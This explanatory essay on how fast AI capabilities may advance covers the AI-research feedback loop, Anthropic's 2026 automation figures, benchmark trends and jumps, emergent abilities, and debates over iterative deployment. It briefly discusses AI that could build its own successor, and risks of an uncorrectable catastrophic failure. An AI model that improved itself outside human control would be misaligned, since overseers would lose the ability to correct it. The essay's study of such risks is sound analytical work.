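Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI cuts the amount one of them needs by a factor of 100. Training then needs 50.5% of the original computing power, so it becomes a little less than twice as efficient. After that, the improvement stops until AI gets better at the other process too.

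AI may improve most easily at work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to such work is more likely in the near term than one across all work. A laboratory could then have a powerful feedback loop in its software while its AI got better at messier jobs at an ordinary pace, and the rest of the economy might change fairly little.

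Some of these limits may loosen as AI earns money. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add an economic loop in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. That condition may well not hold, since tasks that resist automation are the main reason to expect bottlenecks.

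### How strong the loop was in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published new figures on how much of its research and development is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the share at 1 per cent in March, so nearly all of the increase came within about five months.

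Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, it can do large portions of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

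Sarma and colleagues say the most relevant early sign of rapid gains and possible discontinuities is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that planners reconsider long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of that research. Anthropic is either well past that threshold or only halfway to it, depending on whether "substantially" means AL3 or AL4. The figures cover only Anthropic, which compiled them from its own internal records.

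The share of work that AI leads doesn't show how much faster the work gets done, either. Someone who hands a quarter of their job to an assistant may spend much of the saved time checking the results. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged. Anthropic also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

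Staff estimates are higher. When Anthropic surveyed its researchers about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, they estimated their own productivity gain at roughly fourfold. There is good reason to doubt such estimates, because earlier research shows how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys like this. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites that research. It is an outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The review also criticises Anthropic for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it.

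Cunningham and colleagues used the survey to estimate how strong the loop is. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point made research about 15 per cent more productive. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of software adds about 4.5 points. At 15 per cent a point, that nearly doubles how much research people and AI can do, which is about the increase required for the next doubling of efficiency if r is 1.

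The real gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent to it. A doubling of software efficiency would then increase research by only about half, and in the simple model each doubling would take about a third longer than the last. If research is less than twice as fast, as Anthropic's judgement implies, each point added little more than 4 per cent.

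Both calculations assume that nobody hires more researchers or buys more chips. AI companies are doing plenty of both, so their progress can keep speeding up even if the loop alone couldn't sustain that acceleration.

The loop also seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues say that the gain from each point has probably been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders grew a hundredfold in six months. They also cite a comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. Results on standard tests of AI research are more mixed. AI generally does better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but it still fails most complex debugging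 problems.

In a note published by METR (2026), two researchers who co-wrote the paper are less reassuring. They write that none of the proposed bottlenecks has overwhelming evidence behind it, and that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". They also call their own calculation very loose.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more confident. In May 2026 he gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in his newsletter Import AI, argues that much of an AI researcher's work breaks down into tasks that take a person a few hours, and that the best systems can already handle tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. But someone still has to choose the tasks and fit the results together, and that may be the last part to be automated. Forecasters asked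 a related question in August 2025 were more sceptical. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power (chips and software efficiency combined) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, gave 8 per cent.

### Whether physical experiments would slow a takeoff

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that once an AI's self-improvement passes a critical point, the AI reaches superintelligence in "weeks or less". Luuk (2026) objects in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that even a superintelligent AI would need new knowledge about the physical world to develop powerful new technologies, and that the experiments needed to get it take time. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. Even more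 brilliant theorists would still have needed someone to build the machine that found it.

Luuk illustrates the point with a simulation in which an agent tests hypotheses one at a time from a pool of mostly useless ones. A more intelligent agent picks the most useful hypothesis more often, but each test takes just as long. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital version and 100 in the physical version. An agent that always picked the most useful hypothesis needed 9.4 units to finish in the digital version and 902 in the physical one.

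Intelligence did help. An agent that chose well 90 per cent of the time and otherwise guessed finished the physical version 8.9 times as fast as one that chose well 10 per cent of the time. But when most hypotheses were useful, it was only 1.8 times as fast, because even guessing soon produced something useful. Luuk concludes that intelligence greatly speeds up work only on hard problems, and that hard physical problems also require slow tests.

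The simulation can't prove much, because Luuk built the main result into it. The agent can't design a quicker experiment, run a hundred at once or learn from one test that ten others are unnecessary, but a superintelligent scientist might do all three. Luuk says the simulation only illustrates the argument and isn't a realistic model of AI. The Higgs boson example is more persuasive, because nobody has found a way to do that kind of physics without enormous equipment.

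How much the argument matters depends on what "fast" means. Luuk uses the word for anything from minutes to a couple of weeks, and says that major experimental breakthroughs take months to years. That is a good reason to doubt that AI could transform physical technology in two weeks, but not that it could do so in five years.

Luuk also makes an exception for purely digital work, where AI can run tests at computer speed. Much AI research is digital. The loop in which r is 2 needs no new chips, factories or chemistry laboratories, so slow physical experiments wouldn't stop it, though they would delay the new drugs, materials and chips that the resulting AI might design.

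## Has AI progress so far been smooth or jumpy?

On measures that combine many tests, the best AI systems have improved fairly steadily since 2023, apart from a step up and a change of pace in 2024. On some single tests, scores have gone from almost nothing to almost full marks in little more than a year. These results often cover the same systems over the same months, so much of the difference comes from how progress is measured.

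### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Researchers compare AI systems using standard tests called benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that the best systems tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The method comes from educational testing, where two students may never have sat the same exam. If enough other students sat both exams, a statistician can work out which was harder and place everyone on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score a system should get on a benchmark:

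expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the system's capability, or its score on the index. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is its slope, or how quickly scores rise as capability grows. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent on the benchmark. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from test results alone, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

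A benchmark's slope affects how smooth progress looks. Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20 to 80 per cent, a system needs to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. If the index rises by 14 points a year, that gain takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI, so progress would seem much more sudden to someone who followed only ARC-AGI.

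*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that capability rises in a straight line over time, even though the calculation doesn't use dates or computing power. This is decent evidence of smooth progress, but it isn't conclusive, because a different formula for calculating capability might produce a curve.

The index has other weaknesses. Developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Scores also shift a little whenever Epoch adds new results. For example, Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points in one edition and 153.1 in a later one. And a single score doesn't show where a model is stronger or weaker. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering.

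### A steeper line after 2024

The record hardly moved for almost a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus beat it in February 2024 by about a third of a point. Epoch AI estimates that progress then sped up, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 a year afterwards, though it warns that its figures from before 2023 are very uncertain.

A later calculation by Epoch AI starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Since then the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. It has also risen in small steps. Between January 2025 and June 2026, no new record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, less than three months of progress at that pace. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, fits the same trend. It scored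 16 points higher than GPT-5, which was released 13 months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change of pace was real by comparing eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data from the index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML, then measured how well the curve predicted later results on the same measure.

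On the first three, two separate straight lines predicted progress best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. Several curves that bend steadily upwards did nearly as well, so it's unclear exactly how progress sped up. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best.

The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and developers have used those checks to train their models. WeirdML may be the exception because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which makes it much less like that training. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

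There may also have been a second acceleration that public releases only partly show. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's version of the index, and included unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change of pace. That reading is hard to sustain when the unreleased models are included.

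Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. The estimate also covers only one company. In November 2025 Anthropic's best public model was about 3 points behind the record on Epoch's index, and by June 2026 it held the record. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may have been catching up, which would help explain why the overall record shows no similar change.

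### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon measures AI ability in hours of human work. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each one takes. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. They succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to each system's results and finds the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since the start of 2024, so growth has sped up. The choice of starting date greatly affects a forecast, because a horizon that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 196 days grows less than fourfold.

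In March 2026 METR fixed a modelling problem, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Even a 20 per cent cut sets a model back only about a month on a trend where horizons double every 89 days. The lack of long tasks in METR's test set was a bigger problem. By May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. A sudden leap beyond that point would have been hard to tell apart from ordinary growth.

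*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's next set of results. The new tasks include much longer ones, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Growth therefore seems to have continued without a break, but a small jump or pause is hard to rule out because the tasks changed partway through.

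"Smooth" here means doubling at a constant rate. On an ordinary graph in hours, the same results look flat for years and then almost vertical, and someone deciding whether AI can take over a two-day job will care about the hours.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier and a computer often can't mark it right or wrong. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than such forecasts had implied. Four months is a short period, but the objection is reasonable. It is a reason to lower estimates of how fast AI is improving at real work, but it isn't evidence that the improvement comes in jumps.

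### From almost nothing to almost full marks

Progress on individual benchmarks can look far more dramatic. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Six months later the best score was 62.7 per cent.

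| Model | Released | Epoch index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 62.7% |

A gain of 11 points on the index equals about nine months of ordinary progress. On a benchmark with the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, that gain would raise a score from 0.5 per cent to only about 5 per cent. So general improvement alone doesn't explain the rise, unless ARC-AGI-3 has an unusually steep slope. Developers may also have improved their models on this kind of problem once the benchmark existed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra's result "a meaningful step change".

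Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same benchmark on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The lower score used the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The higher score used a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what information stays available to the model as it works. Changing the harness added 37 percentage points, more than the gain from Opus 5 to Astra. The rise from 0.5 per cent in March to 99.9 per cent in September therefore reflects both a better model and a better harness.

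The problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, changed between its two best-known scores. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best system solved about 5 per cent of the original 50 problems in July 2025. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, later found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on that set in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved.

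The corrections probably affected the final score more than the first one, because errors in the answer key had limited how high a system could score. But even with credit for several more problems, the 2025 system would still have been very far from 97 per cent, so most of the rise in those fourteen months must have come from systems getting better at mathematics.

### Fifty correct steps in a row

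A score can jump even when the ability it measures improves gradually. Suppose a task needs 50 steps and one mistake ruins the result. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the chance of completing the task is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 per cent.

| Reliability of each step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps | Length at which half of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
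| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | About 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 7.7% | About 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | About 60% | About 69 steps |

Raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 99 per cent makes success on the 50-step task more than a hundred times as likely, though the improvement seems modest to someone who tests single steps. The last column works like METR's time horizon. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a system can finish, so if errors fall steadily, the horizon keeps doubling.

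This may partly explain why ARC-AGI-3 scores rose so quickly, since solving one of its environments takes many moves. But the calculation is too simple for most real work, because it assumes that mistakes are unrelated and can't be repaired. A programmer who notices a bug fixes it, and an AI that learned to do the same could improve sharply on long tasks without making fewer mistakes on each step. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

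A jump can be real even when there is a smooth trend behind it. An employer who needs all 50 steps of a task done has little use for a system that usually fails around the tenth. For that employer, AI goes from nearly useless to useful over a fairly short period, although anyone who measured single steps could have predicted the change.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about a similar problem in the early 2020s. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it from the smaller models' results. In one of their many examples, versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, got almost no three-digit additions right if they had fewer than about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Above that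 size, accuracy rose sharply. If abilities can appear like this, a developer who enlarges a model might give it an ability nobody expected.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), which argued that the apparent jumps came from the scoring. A test that accepts only the exact answer gives no credit for getting most of the digits right. When they marked arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, GPT-3's performance improved smoothly with size. They also gave the smaller models many more questions and found that these models sometimes got the exact answer, but too rarely for a short test to detect.

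Their other evidence supported the same conclusion. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the apparent emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The three researchers also made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing models just by scoring them strictly enough.

Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-answer scoring could hide gradual gains. The reply showed that it often did, which weakens the claim that abilities appear from nowhere. This finding is of limited help to forecasters, who have to find the smooth measure before the jump and know what level on it makes the ability useful. For example, they can't tell from a falling error in arithmetic when a model will be good enough to do a company's accounts.

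By 2026 a model's size was also a less complete guide to its abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power to answer. A graph of ability against size, like those debated in 2022, would miss much of that improvement. They describe current abilities as "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. They also say the pace of future progress is hard to predict, and that by 2030 it could plausibly slow down, continue as before or accelerate dramatically.

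### Whether reasoning models were a discontinuity

The first reasoning models are the best candidate for a jump in recent AI. Before they came out, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record on Epoch's index with 130 points. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and the full o1 scored 142.7 that December. Counted as one advance, the two models raised the record by 12.7 points in six months.

On AI Impacts' years-of-progress measure, which subtracts the time since the previous record, the size of the jump depends on which earlier pace one chooses:

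| Earlier pace | Progress in o1's gain | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year, the record's pace before April 2024 | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 6 points a year, the pace of models without reasoning | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 3 points a year, the pace from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.2 years | 3.7 years |

None of these comes close to the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. The largest is also the least convincing, because its baseline starts with GPT-4, an unusually strong model for its time, and starting just after one big step makes the next step look bigger. GPT-4 scored 13 points more than a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI released three months later.

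o1 would have needed to score more than 190 points to meet the ten-year cut-off at 6 points a year, and GPT-6 Astra had only 166 almost two years later. The change of pace was arguably more important than the jump. The record rose by 14 points a year instead of 6, and within about nineteen months the extra 8 points a year had added as much as o1's original gain.

It is also unclear how much of this came from a new idea. Epoch notes that, at about the same time, developers began giving models more computing power to answer with, relying more on training that rewards correct results, and having models write out their reasoning. If those inputs grew quickly, the jump may have been smaller relative to the inputs than it was relative to time.

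### What the record can't show about AGI

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility of AI jumping in a single step from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They don't think AI progress looks that discontinuous, and the record since then supports them. Even o1 was only a few years ahead of the trend.

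But the detailed results on Epoch's index cover only about three and a half years. Even if AI were as prone to large, robust jumps as the technologies AI Impacts studied, a period that short would almost certainly contain none, so their absence is weak evidence that none will come.

The index also has no maximum score, and no point on it marks the arrival of AGI. The steady line suggests that AGI will arrive gradually if it only requires more of what the benchmarks already measure. But if AGI also requires an ability that hardly affects current scores, the line could stay straight until a developer adds that ability.

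Judgement may be such an ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of it from METR's November results. Models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. They also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. A count of useful designs can stay at zero while the designs get steadily better, just as the success rate on the 50-step task stays near zero until each step is quite reliable. Nobody can tell from the zero alone whether the models are one year or twenty years away from producing a useful design.

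## Will advanced AI reach people through products they already use?

Most people notice progress in AI when a program they already use starts doing something new, not by following benchmark scores. If companies sell each improvement soon after they make it, the public will use a long series of slightly better systems on the way to AGI. If companies hold improvements back, or customers ignore them, even steady progress could shock people.

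### From chatbot to agent

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it was a chatbot that only replied to messages. People used it mostly for help with writing and coding, according to Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, Fry says that over the past year they have also begun asking it about people, places, products, money and health. ChatGPT has gradually become a general assistant, and many of its users have used it since the launch.

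The latest step is the agent, a program that works on a task over time and acts on its own. OpenAI introduced agents called "dots" in September 2026, and Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes what they can do. A dot runs continuously without waiting for a prompt. It checks the user's email and calendar for changes they may have missed, and it browses websites on its own remote computer. With permission, it can sign in to the user's accounts. It can also make purchases for some US subscribers so far, but they have to confirm each payment.

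Someone who asked ChatGPT in 2023 how to word a complaint to an airline could now ask a dot to find the booking, fill in the complaint form and watch for the reply. OpenAI's customers could get dots without finding a new supplier. The company first offered them on its Pro plan and to some business customers. By December 2026 it had added them to the $20-a-month Plus plan and turned them on by default for organisations on its Enterprise plan.

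The blogger Daniel Miessler thinks AGI may have arrived this way. In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, he is 85 per cent sure that Claude Tag, an Anthropic product, meets his preferred definition of AGI, which is a knowledge worker that a company can install. He had always expected AGI to come from a product rather than a change of model, though he thought a start-up would build it. His definition is much easier to meet than "nearly all the cognitive work people do", and he bases his claim on an impression rather than a test. But AI can suddenly become much more useful while the model stays the same, much as a different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

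### Learning from each release

OpenAI plans its releases on the assumption that AGI will come in steps. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement OpenAI published in early 2025, says the company used to expect a "discontinuous moment" when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

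If AGI arrives in one jump, people can learn little about it from today's AI, so a company can only rehearse by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous. If AGI arrives through a series of systems, a company can study the one people are using now to learn how to make the next one safe. OpenAI therefore practises iterative deployment, which means releasing successive, somewhat stronger systems so that developers and the public learn from each. It claims that this helps it learn more about safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and lets people use AI sooner.

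Ordinary use can reveal faults that testing misses. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. It behaved bizarrely in long conversations, and its developers evidently hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

Scale also helps companies find rare faults. Suppose one conversation in a million goes badly wrong. A company that tests its model with 100,000 conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the fault. If a billion people each have one conversation in a week, it will happen about a thousand times. But those failures will happen to real people, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, objects that gradual releases can expose the world to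 harmful abilities before anyone has fully dealt with them.

OpenAI's 2025 description of the first AGI as a point on a continuum repeated an earlier statement. In that statement, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition would let people work out what they want from AI while the stakes are fairly low. It also predicted that the transition would probably go quickly in its final stages, even if it started slowly. If so, society would have the least time to learn from each release when the systems were most powerful.

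### What Brundage and MIRI object to

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI gives its release of GPT-2, a language model from February 2019, as an example of the caution that made sense when it expected advanced AI to arrive suddenly. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, but longer passages often drifted into nonsense. OpenAI worried about misuse, so it initially withheld the full model and gave a few news outlets access to a demonstration. It then released a partial version, and the full model months later.

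Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, worked on the GPT-2 release and disputes this account of it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He says that OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, and that none of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

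His main worry is that if OpenAI treats its caution over GPT-2 as a mistake, anyone who wants to delay a later model may need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company will "just keep shipping". This seems a fair concern. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but nobody could be sure of that beforehand, so the caution may still have been justified.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them. He doubts that OpenAI can count on this, since some of its systems may differ greatly from earlier ones.

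MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published one author's view in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. The piece mainly objects that the word "continuous" hides how fast OpenAI expects the world to change. OpenAI seems to use the word to mean something more like slow and manageable, not just in line with the earlier trend. Yet OpenAI's statement predicts that the world after AGI will probably differ more from today's than today's does from the world of the 1500s, and that AGI's transformative effects will start within a few years.

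OpenAI said only when the transformation would start, so MIRI's author goes slightly too far in concluding that OpenAI is predicting centuries of change in a few years. But even if five centuries of change took fifty years, the world would be changing ten times as fast as before, and few people would call that gradual. Being able to predict such a change also wouldn't make it safe.

The MIRI piece also argues that trial and error is a poor method when one error could kill everyone. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment is convincing for faults like Sydney's, which embarrassed a company but which engineers could fix. It is much less convincing for a system so powerful that nobody could correct its first serious failure. OpenAI partly accepts this. It said in its 2025 statement that some future models may be too risky for general release, in which case it might limit them to trusted users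 or release only technologies that the AI has developed.

### Building superintelligence before selling anything

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence. The company planned a "straight shot", which meant building superintelligence without first selling weaker products. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether that was still the plan, and he answered, "Maybe."

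Sutskever sees advantages in having no products, because a company that sells them has to compete every day and make difficult trade-offs to keep up. It also needs engineers and salespeople, and it uses much of its computing power to run models for customers. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion, far less than its largest rivals, but Sutskever said the gap was much smaller if you counted only the money left for research. Patel replied that, by public estimates, companies like OpenAI were spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that they divided that money among many projects. He may be right, but a company with no products would still have to do its research with much less money.

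He gave two reasons the plan might change. Superintelligence could take a long time to build, which would make waiting less practical. He also saw a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people could see it. An essay about what AI will do may be interesting, but he called watching an AI do it "incomparable".

Over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI early and in steps. "You've got to be showing the thing," he said. His reason was that future AI is very hard to imagine. He compared it to imagining being old and frail, which people can talk about without really grasping. He thinks even most people who work on AI can't imagine much more powerful systems, because those systems will be too different from what they see every day.

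Sutskever expected behaviour to change as AI became visibly more powerful. Governments and the public would want to act, and fierce competitors would start to work together on safety. AI companies would also become much more cautious once their systems stopped seeming weak. He thought AI seemed weak at the time because of its mistakes.

That last point also exposes a weakness in his argument for early release. A demonstration shows people only the current system, and if its mistakes make it seem harmless, they may worry too little about its successor. Showing AI to the public works best when the company shows its strongest system, which may be the one it has most reason to keep private.

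Patel offered a different argument for gradual release. He said aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he could think of no field in which people had made something safe mainly by thinking about it. The comparison supports releasing weaker systems early, but MIRI's objection still applies to the strongest ones, because people can fix aeroplanes after a crash but might not survive a failure of the strongest AI.

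The two plans may also be more alike than they sound. Sutskever said he would release AI gradually even after a straight shot, and that the choice was about what to release first. He imagined the product as something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, who knows little and would need time to learn each job, but could quickly become a programmer or a doctor. Patel pointed out that many copies could learn different jobs at once and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do. The period of adjustment might therefore be short.

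### Why adoption can lag behind invention

Even if companies release everything they build, people may take a long time to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to widespread use into four stages. Invention produces a new AI method, and innovation turns it into a product. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use that product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which sometimes happens only after organisations, habits or laws have changed. They expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades because each stage has its own speed limit.

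Reasoning models, the best candidate for a jump in recent AI, are an example. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year after OpenAI released the first ones, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users were using one on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which came with an automatic switch that could choose a reasoning model for the user. This change to a default setting brought reasoning models to many users almost at once.

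Narayanan and Kapoor cite research showing that electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from adding electric power to their old buildings. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

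Safety concerns also slow AI products down. Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed very accurate when the company tested it, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Hospitals have good reason to adopt the next such tool slowly. For similar reasons, self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, whereas AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that could lose millions of games without hurting anyone, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself.

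The number of people using AI has grown much faster than these examples suggest. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, collects the figures that OpenAI has published:

| Date | People using ChatGPT each week |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
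| February 2026 | More than 900 million |
| Late August 2026 | More than 1 billion |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

Growth slowed sharply after October 2025 and then picked up again. By December 2026 more than 100 million people, about one in twelve users, were paying.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against reading too much into such numbers. They point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later, because most of the the people who were curious about it had already tried it. These figures were already out of date as evidence of a lasting slowdown when they published them in September 2025, because ChatGPT had reached about 700 million weekly users by July.

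In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. But most used it infrequently, and it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The same research estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were about 25 per cent more productive in the hours when they used AI. A survey of doctors shows a similar pattern. Most used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

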